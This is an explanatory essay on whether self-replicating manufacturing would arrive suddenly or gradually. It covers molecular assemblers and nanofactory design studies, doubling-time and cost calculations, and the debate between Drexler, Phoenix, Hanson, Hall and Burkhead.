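# Would self-replicating manufacturing arrive suddenly or gradually?

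## What self-replicating manufacturing is and what would count as a sudden change

Self-replicating manufacturing is production by machines that can make more machines like themselves. Factories today depend on other factories for their equipment. A car plant buys its robots, the robot maker buys bearings and chips, and the chip plant buys machines from a supplier that has many suppliers of its own. A self-replicating system would make much of its own equipment. Given materials, energy and instructions, it could build a working copy of itself, and the copy could do the same. Proposals range from programmable machines too small to see under an ordinary microscope to robot factories that build robot factories. Since the 1980s, engineers, economists and futurists have disagreed about what would follow if one of them worked well. Some expect goods to become very cheap in a short time and the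 first owner to become very powerful. Others expect the technology to improve gradually in an economy of large, specialised plants.

### The machines in question

A bacterium is a familiar example of a self-replicating system. In warm broth, one cell can become two in well under an hour. But *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, since each depends on the food web around it. It suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly. A machine can likewise copy itself and still need a great deal from outside. The usual measure of this is closure, the share of its own parts, by value, that a manufacturing system can make.

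An assembler is a proposed programmable molecular machine that builds structures, including copies of itself, by placing molecules where instructed. The glossary of Nanotechnology Now likens it to a computer-driven machine shop. One assembler could never make anything big enough to pick up, so a user would need enormous numbers of them, and self-copying is the proposed way to get them. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* gives the example of programming a fleet of assemblers to build a sailboat from cheap molecules. To make this seem less absurd, it notes that whales are large and complicated, yet each one grew from a microscopic cell that divided again and again.

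A nanofactory is a proposed enclosed factory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would build large products from molecular parts. For example, it might take in simple chemicals and a data file and produce a laptop. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, described arrays of tiny fixed devices that would bring reactive molecules together to form small blocks. Larger devices would join the blocks into bigger pieces. A nanofactory could build another, most likely as several separate pieces that fit together.

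Atomically precise manufacturing is Drexler's later name for the technology as a whole, which would make large products with programmed control over where atoms or molecules go. A typical product would be a flawless diamond strut built to the specifications in a data file. The better-known word "nanotechnology" covers much more. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, complained that scientists were using it for two distinct fields, one of which consisted largely of putting very small particles into sunscreen, paint and clothing. Moving single atoms does not by itself qualify as atomically precise manufacturing. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but their method could not make a large object to order.

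Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. Laboratories can perform some of the elementary steps. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) reports on an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, and *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) reports on the mechanical assembly of small carbon structures.

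It is unsettled whether anyone could go from there to a factory. GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, found no scientific consensus that the technology is feasible even in principle. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but its committee would not treat them as a reliable guide to what such systems could do. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who found the vision convincing around 1990, added a sceptical note in July 2026 to a notebook page, *Nanotechnology* (1995), saying that molecular technology keeps improving but that what people build is wet and chemical and looks more like biology than clockwork.

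The dispute over speed is therefore about what would happen if somebody got such a machine to work. The same question applies to robot factories made of ordinary metal parts, which would not require the difficult chemistry.

### Where the idea came from

The theory of self-copying machines is older than any plan to build with molecules. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted design principles for very complex machines and looked to living things for them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of this work, describes his design, which has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape of instructions. When the control unit feeds in a tape that describes a machine, the building unit makes that machine and the copying unit copies the tape. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the result is a second apparatus with its own tape.

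The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy without interpreting it. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Because the building unit could follow any tape, von Neumann's self-copying machine was also a general manufacturing machine. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was also looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could reproduce. His design did not provide for fuel, energy or repair. He died in 1957 before finishing *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and edited for publication in 1966.

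In the December 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), which made little impression at the time, the physicist Richard Feynman proposed a way to manufacture things at the smallest scale. Remote-controlled mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size would make ten sets of hands a quarter of their own size, and so on until "a billion tiny factories" were all working at once. A billion lathes at one four-thousandth of normal scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe, so the material would cost next to nothing. Feynman also saw nothing in physics to prevent people from arranging atoms one by one, provided that the result was chemically stable. His machines would have made smaller machines, and then many machines of one size, so they would not quite have copied themselves in von Neumann's sense.

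Drexler worked out his own version in the 1970s, before he had heard of Feynman's talk, according to Keiper. He published a first paper in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle credit *Engines of Creation* with the first generic design for a molecular assembler. In the best-known scene of Drexler's book, workers pump assemblers into a vat, where a "seed" holds the plans for a rocket engine. The assemblers multiply and join up, and the engine is finished in less than a day.

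By the time of his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler had abandoned the idea of a vat of tiny free-standing replicators. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) explains that he had come to see them as needlessly complex and inefficient, and thought desktop-scale factories would work better. *Nanosystems* also argued for a narrower range of materials and products, to a stricter standard of proof. Critics have often addressed only *Engines of Creation* or only *Nanosystems* and believed their objections applied to both.

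### Three things people call a tipping point

In the same 2006 text, Drexler predicted that "past a certain threshold" these developments would burst out of the microscopic world and transform technology on a planetary scale. He did not specify in that passage what kind of threshold he meant. People use terms like "breakthrough" and "tipping point" for at least three different events, and distinguishing them makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

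A cost threshold is the point at which a new way of making things becomes cheaper than the old one for a wide range of goods. The new machines serve niche markets until they cross this threshold, which gives ordinary buyers a reason to switch.

A production system reaches its growth threshold when the inputs it cannot make for itself no longer limit its expansion. Below the threshold, its stock of machines can grow only about as fast as outsiders supply the missing parts. Above it, the limits are raw materials, energy, space and how fast the machines copy themselves.

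The leader's advantage becomes decisive when rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Whether this happens depends as much on the rivals as on the machine. It matters how far behind they are, what weapons they already have, and whether they can buy, copy or steal the design.

Suppose a firm sells a cabinet that makes furniture, tools and clothes at a tenth of the shop price, and can make every part of another cabinet except one control chip. The cabinet has clearly passed the cost threshold. But if chip makers can raise their output by only 20 percent a year, the number of cabinets cannot grow much faster than that for long, even if each one could copy its own frame in an afternoon. And because the firm sells to anyone who pays, including foreign governments, it has no decisive advantage. By contrast, a factory in the desert that copied itself entirely from sand and sunlight, but made everything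 at five times the usual price, would pass only the growth threshold. So a good argument that nanofactory products would be cheap does not establish that the number of nanofactories would explode, let alone that the first owner would win a war.

Doubling time, an idea that recurs throughout the dispute, is the time that a stock of machines or an economy takes to double in size. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Drexler works out the figure for a single replicator in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. He assumed that the replicator contained a billion atoms, a generous allowance for the parts he had listed, and that it could place a million atoms per second. It would then copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours at that pace is 36 doublings, enough to turn one replicator into almost 69 billion, provided that feedstock and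 energy kept up and nothing overheated. Much of the later argument is about these conditions.

Economies of scale are the fall in cost per unit as a plant or a production run gets larger. If a die for stamping car doors costs a million dollars, it adds a thousand dollars to the cost of each door when a plant stamps a thousand of them, but one dollar when it stamps a million. This is a large part of why the world makes its goods in big factories that each produce a narrow range of products. A general-purpose plant, by contrast, makes many kinds of product from few kinds of input without retooling. A desktop nanofactory would be an extreme case, because each new product would need a new data file instead of a new die, although somebody would still have to pay for the design.

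### Sudden compared with what

Self-replicating manufacturing could arrive late and still arrive suddenly. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler expected in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within about 30 years. *The slow road to digital matter* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would come around 2025. Both dates have passed, which is some evidence about how hard the problem is but doesn't show how quickly change would follow once someone solved it.

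A change is sudden only relative to some baseline, and one possible baseline is the past trend in price. Suppose a product's cost falls tenfold in two years. If the product had been getting 3 percent cheaper each year, a fall that size would have taken about 76 years at the old rate, so the change is a very large jump. If it had been getting 40 percent cheaper each year, as some electronic goods have, the same fall would have taken four and a half years anyway.

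A second way to judge suddenness is to compare the doubling time with the lead time, which is how long the first group has a capability before its rivals get it. A group with a one-year lead whose stock of machines doubles every month could increase that stock about 4,000-fold before anyone else began, if nothing else slowed it down. If the stock doubles every two years, the same lead leaves the group with about 40 percent more machines than it started with, which is probably no more than a commercial success. The same technology could therefore count as sudden if the leading firm is a year ahead, but gradual if it is only a week ahead.

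A change could also count as sudden if it happened faster than institutions could respond. Legislatures, courts, armies and schools often take years or decades to adapt. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. By this standard, a ten-year shift that appeared as a smooth curve in price data could still be too fast for the countries whose factories it closed.

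How much warning people would have is a separate question from how fast the change would be, since even a fast change could be foreseen. The specialists GiveWell interviewed, including Drexler, thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden rise in dangerous capabilities would surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government had run a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project is.

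### The two positions

Drexler is the main source of the view that change would be fast, and the case for it rests on engineering calculations of quick, cheap production. Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and the futurist Michael Anissimov took a similar view and warned that the technology could set off an arms race. Anissimov's *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry* quotes an account in which Drexler reasoned that if somebody was going to develop the technology anyway, it was crucial that a democracy do it first. That reasoning makes most sense if being first would matter a great deal.

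The economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall and the essayist Lyle Burkhead expect self-replicating machines to arrive gradually, improving piece by piece while trade with the rest of the economy continues. This view doesn't imply that the machines are impossible. Hall, for example, proposed an extravagant application, a "utility fog" of tiny robots that could take the shape of almost any object, and in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* he modelled how a population of replicators would grow.

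Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, fits neither side. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, later collected in a volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive smoothly, with no country ever getting an abrupt advantage, mainly because products would still be hard to design and debug after they became easy to make. He did not think the same of AI, where he expected each improvement to speed up the next more strongly and the gaps between leading projects to be wider.

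## Engineering studies that predicted fast, cheap production

The engineering calculations behind the case for a fast change start from the speed of very small machines. They can move so quickly that a molecular machine could process its own weight of material in minutes or hours. If it spent that time building a copy of itself, and the copies did the same, the number of machines would grow exponentially. The inputs would be common chemicals and electricity. Drexler and the engineers who followed him concluded that output would become plentiful and that the cost of most goods would fall towards the cost of their materials and energy. They published numbers for most of this reasoning, so readers can check which numbers follow from physics and which are guesses.

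### Why small machines would work quickly

In 1986, Drexler argued that assemblers could work fast because their arms would be so short. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he calculated that an assembler arm making a million movements a second would be as slow, for its size, as a human arm moving once a minute. He added that some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second, without a conveyor to bring them each new molecule.

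Copying time also depends on how many atoms the replicator contains. Drexler's estimate of about 17 minutes left a wide margin, because he based it on a billion atoms, though the replicator's parts came to fewer than 150 million, most of them in a simple computer.

Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, used a scaling rule to estimate how quickly a tool could place its own weight in atoms. Shrinking a tool tenfold in every dimension cuts its mass a thousandfold and makes it work about ten times as fast, so if it still places one atom at a time, it can place its own weight 10,000 times sooner. Phoenix started with a scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a fine tip, weighs about two kilograms and might perform ten operations a second. At one carbon atom per operation, it would need about 10^25 seconds, or some 300 million billion years, to place its own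 weight. A version a million times smaller in each dimension would do so 10^24 times sooner. Phoenix gave the result as 100 seconds, though the inputs work out nearer to ten. Phoenix thought even 10,000 seconds would be good enough for a very worthwhile technology, since an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

Smaller living things also tend to replicate faster. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial replicators. The trend was t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4), with the time t in seconds and the mass M in kilograms. It gives a little under an hour for something with the mass of a bacterium and about seven months for something that weighs a kilogram. A 100-ton self-copying lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s was supposed to take a year. Freitas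 and Merkle concluded that large replicators made of large parts would copy themselves too slowly to attract investors, who would wait years for a factory that might be obsolete when it was finished. They added that nobody knew whether the biological trend holds for machines.

A desktop nanofactory would beat this trend because it would contain a huge number of tiny machines working in parallel. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the one in Drexler's *Nanosystems* as weighing about a kilogram and turning a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product in about an hour. It would have ten stages, each using larger machines than the last to join larger parts more slowly. If it could make all of its own components, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

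Much of the speed Drexler predicted came from "mills", in which belts carry molecules past fixed stations that each perform one chemical operation. Phoenix later decided against mills for an early design because nobody had worked out how many different stations it would take to make all the parts of all the stations, and the set might be large and hard to design. A robot arm that can perform any operation avoids this problem, but it is slower and wastes more energy. Szabo expected the same tradeoff throughout industry, and thought manufacturers would probably give up orders of magnitude in efficiency to gain flexibility.

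Errors are another constraint on copying. In 1991 Drexler suggested that assemblers could keep their error rate to one in a trillion. A kilogram of diamond contains roughly 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even at that rate about 50 trillion would be misplaced, and a large machine would have to work despite these errors. A small replicator can tolerate fewer errors. Merkle had designed a simple assembler that would make two copies of itself and destroy itself in releasing them. If half of the copies failed, the population would stop growing. Phoenix calculated that the assembler would need an error rate better than one in 25 million, and probably close to one in a billion.

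### Sixty doublings

A very small assembler might weigh 10^-18 kilograms. Starting from one assembler, the stock would reach one kilogram after about 60 doublings and a million tonnes after another 30.

| Doubling time | Time to one kilogram | Time to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 17 hours | 25 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days | 4 days |
| 1 day | 2 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 5 years | 7.5 years |

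The total time depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting mass. Making the first machine a hundred times heavier would save fewer than seven doublings, whereas the total time rises in direct proportion to the doubling time. If an engineer predicts a doubling time of two and a half days and it is actually five years, the total time will be about 700 times longer than predicted.

The growth also depends on the copies making more copies. Mike Treder, the executive director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, said in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that each tabletop factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly". A single factory that made one copy every 12 hours would need almost 14 years to make ten thousand. If every copy also made copies at that rate, it would take about a week. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*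 (2014), Phoenix calculated that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, predicted that the doubling time for capital would fall to "mere days or less".

All these figures assume that only the copying time limits growth. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considered how heat would also limit a disaster that Drexler had warned about, in which replicators escape and consume living matter. With a copying time of 100 seconds and no other constraint, the growth formula implies that they would consume the whole biosphere in about two hours. But the replicators would give off heat. If they spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months, nearly 7,000 times as long. A faster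 spread would be hotter and so easier to detect. Freitas meant the calculation as an outer bound, and considered it highly unlikely that such replicators could arise by accident. Manufacturing does not need them, as Drexler and Phoenix argued in a paper reported on by Energy Daily.

### From one fabricator to a tabletop factory

Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) gives the most detailed argument for a sudden arrival. Phoenix assumed that one working fabricator already existed, a molecular machine about 200 nanometres wide that could make small parts and another fabricator under computer control. He then asked how long it would take to get from there to a tabletop factory.

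In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one block about its own size. Simple cranes press eight blocks together to make a block twice as wide, then press eight of those together, and so on. After 19 rounds the block is 10.5 centimetres wide. The finished block can be hollow and intricate inside, and it can unfold into something much larger after it leaves the factory. The factory would be about a metre wide and half a metre deep, and mostly empty space. It would have a mass of about 9.4 kilograms without coolant and make up to 4 kilograms of product every three hours.

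The three-hour estimate came from Merkle's assembler, which would have taken 28 hours to put together a billion atoms because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid. Merkle calculated that the internal machinery could run ten times faster without this limit. He also told Phoenix that a hundredfold increase "should work if you're careful", which would cut the cycle to about 15 minutes. Phoenix settled on three hours and called it "plausible, though not defensible", since no detailed design of a fabricator existed.

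Energy use would be high. Phoenix allowed 10^-17 joules per atom, or about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. A factory working at full speed would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, as much as a hundred electric kettles. Phoenix proposed to carry the heat away in a fluid full of tiny ice capsules, flowing at a little under two litres a second.

Background radiation would damage any given fabricator only about once in 4,000 years, but the factory would contain so many that about ten billion would fail in each cycle. Phoenix therefore put nine fabricators wherever the factory needed eight, and did the same at each of the next three levels of assembly. This adds about 60 percent to the mass of the fabricators and makes a breakdown of the whole factory very unlikely. When a fabricator fails, the factory shuts it down with its bad block still inside, and a neighbouring fabricator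 makes a replacement. For a product as intricate as another factory, Phoenix allowed an extra cycle for such repairs.

With these allowances, a finished factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Getting from one fabricator to the first factory would take longer, because each device on the way would build a version with twice its own capacity:

- 12 doublings, at two cycles each, would produce a flat sheet of 4,096 fabricators.
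- The sheet would spend three cycles making a "production module", which has several thousand fabricators and its own computer.
- 44 more doublings, at five cycles or more each, would give a full-sized factory.

The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time".

Phoenix did not expect the process to go that fast. In an interview with Rawstern (2003) in *All About Bootstrapping*, he estimated that it would take about three months, roughly twice the minimum. He also said that the technology "could happen quite suddenly", leaving governments no time to make policy after the event. He thought a crash programme might produce the fabricator in four or five years, and he expected somebody to have built it before 2015.

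Nobody has built a fabricator. The failed forecast was about building one, whereas the design study assumed that one already existed. The forecast's failure therefore doesn't refute the study's estimate of 40 days, but it does suggest that the study left out the hardest part. Lewis (2009) noted that Phoenix's proposal avoids the question of how to construct the first fabricator. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) still found only a handful of relevant physical experiments.

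### What the goods would cost

Merkle linked self-copying to price in a 1995 book chapter, *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing*. *Self-Replicating Systems in Nanotechnology*, a later conference abstract by Merkle and Freitas, called self-replicating systems "an obvious and very effective route" to lower manufacturing costs. The price of an ordinary product includes part of the cost of the factory, and the factory's price includes part of the cost of the factories that made its machines. If a machine copies itself without human labour, most of these costs disappear, leaving the cost of materials and energy. Farming already works a little like this. Seeds and livestock copy themselves, and many farm products are cheap commodities.

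Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, estimated what goods made by a household nanofactory would cost. His hypothetical machine weighs 10 kilograms, makes a kilogram of goods an hour, runs half the time and lasts ten years, so it produces about 44,000 kilograms in its life. At a purchase price of $4,400, the machine adds ten cents to the cost of each kilogram. Freitas allowed at least another 20 cents for taxes, licences, insurance, designers' fees and similar expenses, which brings the minimum to 30 cents a kilogram before materials and energy. Those would add to the cost, although natural gas, a possible feedstock, sold for only about 17 cents a kilogram wholesale at the time.

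Freitas arrived at a price of $4,400 for a machine that might cost $10 to make because he doubted that any company would sell a nanofactory that could build nanofactories, since each sale would create a competitor. He expected manufacturers to lock the machines so that they could not copy themselves, and governments to support the locks for safety reasons. Manufacturers would then make the copies in their own plants and charge as much as buyers were willing to pay. Freitas also simply assumed that the machines would take 20 years to reach nearly every home.

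Phoenix's early factory would be much more expensive to run than Freitas's. With cooling included, it would use up to 250 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product, which Phoenix priced at just under $20. At that rate, the electricity for a five-kilogram chair would cost nearly $100. A chair made of something like diamond could be far lighter, and Freitas thought that a car might lose nine-tenths of its weight. Even so, the first nanofactories would probably be competitive for some goods long before others. Phoenix expected their computers and some of their medical, aerospace and military hardware to be competitive "at almost any price". Chairs, bricks and potatoes would need a more efficient machine to be competitive.

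The cost of feedstock is more uncertain. Phoenix observed that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram. He expected a fabricator to need only simple chemicals and to remove impurities itself, but he put off estimating the cost until somebody had designed a fabricator.

Electricity would also limit how fast the factories could multiply. Phoenix calculated that a large, one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for about 12,000 new nanofactories a day, and suggested that the world could have enough of them in a few months. The world had about six billion people in 2003, so making one factory for every ten people in four months would take the full output of more than 400 such stations, not counting the energy needed for feedstock. Phoenix proposed that the factories build solar collectors. That might work, but the doubling time would then have to include the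 time needed to make the collectors, find land for them and set them up.

### Support equipment and debugging

Karl Gallagher, who blogs as selenite0, made a similar point about the factory's supporting equipment. In 2004 he thought Phoenix's basic design could be made to work. But a machine that needs 200 kilowatts and a constant flow of ice-cold fluid is useless without a power supply and a cooling plant, and each copy needs its own. Gallagher expected that making the nanofactory itself would be a small fraction of the total job.

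Phoenix replied that the cooling plant could be thin and light, though he admitted that he had not calculated its mass. If the support equipment weighed ten times as much as the factory, a factory producing 4 kilograms every three hours could copy itself and all its equipment in a little over three days. That is still very fast by ordinary industrial standards, so extra weight alone is not a good argument for gradual change. Gallagher's objection is stronger if the nanofactory cannot make the equipment at all, perhaps because the equipment needs metals or fluids that a carbon-based process can't supply. The factories would then stay below the growth threshold, however fast they could copy themselves.

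Gallagher also disputed some of the working speeds. Phoenix had written that moving the blocks through the factory would take a few seconds, but Gallagher calculated 23 minutes, even with several cranes working at once. That is a minor delay in a three-hour cycle. Phoenix's plan also relied on engineers designing the whole sequence of devices on computers in advance, so that each device could start on the next as soon as it existed. Gallagher raised the more serious objection that simulations cannot identify "unknown unknowns", which in his view are always the biggest problems in a new technology. He mentioned dirt in the feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum, and fragments breaking off experimental products.

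Phoenix's 40-day estimate covers about 60 different devices. If each design had a 99 percent chance of working the first time, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 would work would be about 55 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about one in 550. The designs resemble one another, so the real odds of all 60 working would be better, but the engineers would also be likely to repeat the same mistake in many devices. If each device needed a week of repair and redesign, the 40 days would become about 15 months.

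Phoenix had already answered a similar objection from Kaehler, who argued in 1996 that there would be no sudden disruption because people would have to test every new product and technique. Phoenix replied that a nanofactory could build a prototype in hours, so debugging would be more like debugging software than fixing a conventional machine, and that designers could reuse a few standard blocks they already knew worked. This reply has some merit, but programmers can read every line of a faulty program, while a faulty fabricator is too small to see under an ordinary microscope. Phoenix himself warned that an electron microscope might damage the bonds in the machine it was examining. Big software projects also often take years, even though programmers can test changes quickly.

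In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky held that products would still be hard to design and debug once they were easy to make. The whole literature is weak on this point. Its physical assumptions were conservative. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a machine that he thought needed 150 million, and Phoenix assumed high energy use and plenty of spare parts. But neither included a comparable margin for designs that fail for unforeseen reasons.

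However, debugging would delay the first factory much more than the second, because copies could use the same design once it worked. A long struggle to build the first factory would give rivals and governments more warning, but the number of factories could still grow very quickly afterwards.

### Would the first nanofactory be any good?

Michael Anissimov expected the first nanofactories to have many faults, such as a narrow range of materials and heavy power and cooling needs. He still predicted that the first system to cross an "adoption tipping point" would lead to a "near-exponential flood" of factories and products, unless strict rules prevented the machines from copying themselves. He thought the first successful model might become one of the most widely distributed.

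J. Storrs Hall disagreed in the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*. He pictured the early machines as unreliable, expensive laboratory devices that skilled scientists would have to guide through thousands of steps. They would make very few products and be "very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down". He compared owning one to owning ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1946, when hardly anybody knew how to get useful work out of it and computers that ordinary people could use were decades away. He added that even an advanced nanofactory would be little help at first, like a modern supercomputer given to someone in 1946 with no software and a panel of switches instead of a keyboard.

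Anissimov, quoted in Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?*, replied that Hall had placed the difficulties at the wrong stage. A nanofactory would have more moving parts than a $100 million factory, far too many to control by hand, so its basic operations would already have to be automatic for it to work at all. Engineers would have met the worst problems earlier, with single assemblers or small groups of them. He thought the microchip was a better comparison than the computer, because users treat a chip as a sealed box that either works or doesn't, and chips have spread nearly everywhere.

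Anissimov and Hall disagreed partly because they used "nanofactory" differently. Anissimov meant the mature desktop machine, while Hall included crude ancestors that could copy themselves only in theory. In the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, Hall suggested that the name would end up on ordinary 3D printers that had gradually acquired finer features. He saw no reason to expect a sudden jump in what these printers could do. He also thought billion-dollar plants would be making nanofactories long before a tabletop machine could make another, since large, specialised equipment is cheaper and faster at any given stage. Yet his model of how factories grow ends in an even more dramatic takeoff than Anissimov's, though much later, after a long period in which nanofactories are useful but limited and fairly expensive.

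Hall's remark about breakdowns suggests where a tipping point would lie. A population of self-replicating machines grows if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy before it wears out, and dies away if each makes fewer. Just above this threshold, growth is slow. At an average of 1.1 copies, the population takes about seven machine lifetimes to double, compared with one lifetime at two copies. So if engineers improved reliability gradually, growth would start slowly and speed up as the machines got better. A sudden flood of machines would require them to go from barely working to very reliable in a short time, and neither Anissimov nor Hall had direct evidence about how long that would take.

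### What a design study can say about arrival

Robin Hanson wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He agreed that physical law permits the technology, that it would make production and retooling far faster, and that the cost of making one more item would usually be close to the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials.

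Hanson objected to Drexler's timing. In *Radical Abundance*, published that year, Drexler had described a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding at Internet speeds". Hanson could find no argument for this except that a mature nanofactory would do things quickly. He pointed out that a jet can fly around the world in a couple of days, but that this hardly meant the first nation with any industry could take over the world. He argued that a wide range of intermediate abilities lay between existing technology and Drexler's, and that Drexler wrote as if everyone could skip them.

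Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. The guess is loose, since at a steady pace his percentages leave anywhere from about 60 to 240 years, and it is hard to know what "30 percent of the way" to a nanofactory would mean. One of his readers objected that the estimate assumes human minds will do the work, and that machine intelligence could speed things up. Hall had predicted that fairly capable AI would be helping to design products by the time nanofactories worked, and a trend drawn from decades of human research can't rule that out.

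The criticism that nobody had argued for suddenness is fair to Drexler but less fair to Phoenix, whose sequence of 60 devices in 40 days is such an argument. Its weakness is that it starts with a fabricator that can already build reliable machines out of diamond, including another fabricator. Most of the development in Hanson's landscape would have to happen before such a fabricator existed.

Drexler compared his method to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's, the Russian schoolteacher who showed on paper that rockets could reach space. The comparison is a good one, and it also supports Hanson's argument. Tsiolkovsky published his main result in 1903 and was right about the physics. The first satellite went up in 1957, after a long series of smaller rockets that could not reach orbit but were good enough to find buyers, mostly armies. His equations could be used to calculate the speed a rocket had to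 reach, but not to predict how many inferior rockets would come first or who would build them. Similarly, if the chemistry works, Phoenix's study gives a reasonable idea of how fast a mature nanofactory could copy itself and how much power it would need. It offers very little evidence about whether that machine would come as a surprise or as the latest model in a long line.

By 2014 Phoenix thought self-replicating manufacturing could arrive either suddenly or gradually. In his conversation with GiveWell, he described a secret government programme that might develop it in as little as ten years, without warning, and an open community of hobbyists and academics who would develop it piece by piece, leaving society time to adjust. He now considered the open route safer, reversing his earlier position.

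## The economic case for large, specialised factories

Whether anyone would want to own a nanofactory depends on what else is for sale. People who expect gradual change think the division of labour among large, specialised plants makes the world rich, and that a machine that made everything by itself would struggle to compete with them. Lyle Burkhead and Robin Hanson set out much of this argument on a mailing list in 1996, and Hanson developed it over the next dozen years.

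### Free labour

In September 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for future-technology enthusiasts, argued over whether molecular manufacturing would make goods almost free. Burkhead asked why goods were not free already. Merkle had said that diamond-like material would be as cheap as potatoes. *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (Clark, 1996) quotes Burkhead asking why it would not be more like silk, orchids or caviar, which are expensive even though they also come from living things that copy themselves. Clark answered that silkworms can reproduce only in a very particular and complicated environment. Burkhead agreed, and thought that some molecular products would always be harder to grow than others for similar reasons.

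Self-copying does not guarantee a low price. Burkhead (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, expected molecular manufacturing to emerge inside the existing economy, with elaborate buildings, costly specialised equipment, highly skilled staff and investors who wanted to recover their money. Hanson (1996), in the same thread, called this the simplest scenario and said anyone who expected something else should explain why.

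Burkhead's most original argument was about labour. Rich Artym, another member, had suggested that anyone could program a nanosystem to grow a saltwater pipeline from their own land to the ocean. In *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, Burkhead (1996) replied with the example of a pipeline from a back yard to the Saudi oil fields. One person could have it by the end of the following year if the heads of Exxon, IBM, the engineering firm Bechtel and the biotechnology firm Genentech took orders and put all their staff on the job for free. Burkhead then imagined the same staff at the size of mites, with the same skills and equivalent tools. The project would be no more plausible, because the miniature companies would have no more reason to work for free than the real ones.

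Burkhead concluded that nanotechnology seemed dizzying because it assumed intelligent workers who cost nothing, and that moving atoms one by one was "a red herring". Burkhead claimed that molecular manufacturing would be "just agribusiness" without such workers, and that they could never exist because anything with human intelligence would refuse to work for free.

The point about cheapness is good. Somebody has to design the pipeline, survey the route and deal with unexpected rock, and small tools don't make that work cheaper. The claim about wages is much weaker, and Burkhead gave no real argument for it. An AI system that designs pipelines may be expensive to run, but the price of its work doesn't have to cover a worker's rent, and competition among the owners of such systems could push that price down towards the cost of computers and electricity.

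A 1999 reply to Burkhead, *Re: LIST: the Gooies*, pointed out that many products would need no intelligence during manufacture. A machine with a large catalogue of finished designs could make a violin or a sandwich on request, but not a submarine if it had no design for one. People would still have to pay the designers, but once per design instead of once per violin. This works well for violins, which can all be the same, but badly for pipelines because each crosses different ground.

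Artym thought Burkhead had missed the main point. Artym (1996) argued that the factories would lose their reason to exist because the means of production, as well as the products, would become nearly free. Artym later added that software would handle retooling, and that an assembler's development cost, spread over endless copies, would come to nothing. Anders Sandberg (1996) objected that an assembler could build an identical assembler, but a better one, or one for use in the bloodstream or in space, would require some work and expertise. New kinds of machine would therefore still cost money to develop, even if copies of existing ones were cheap.

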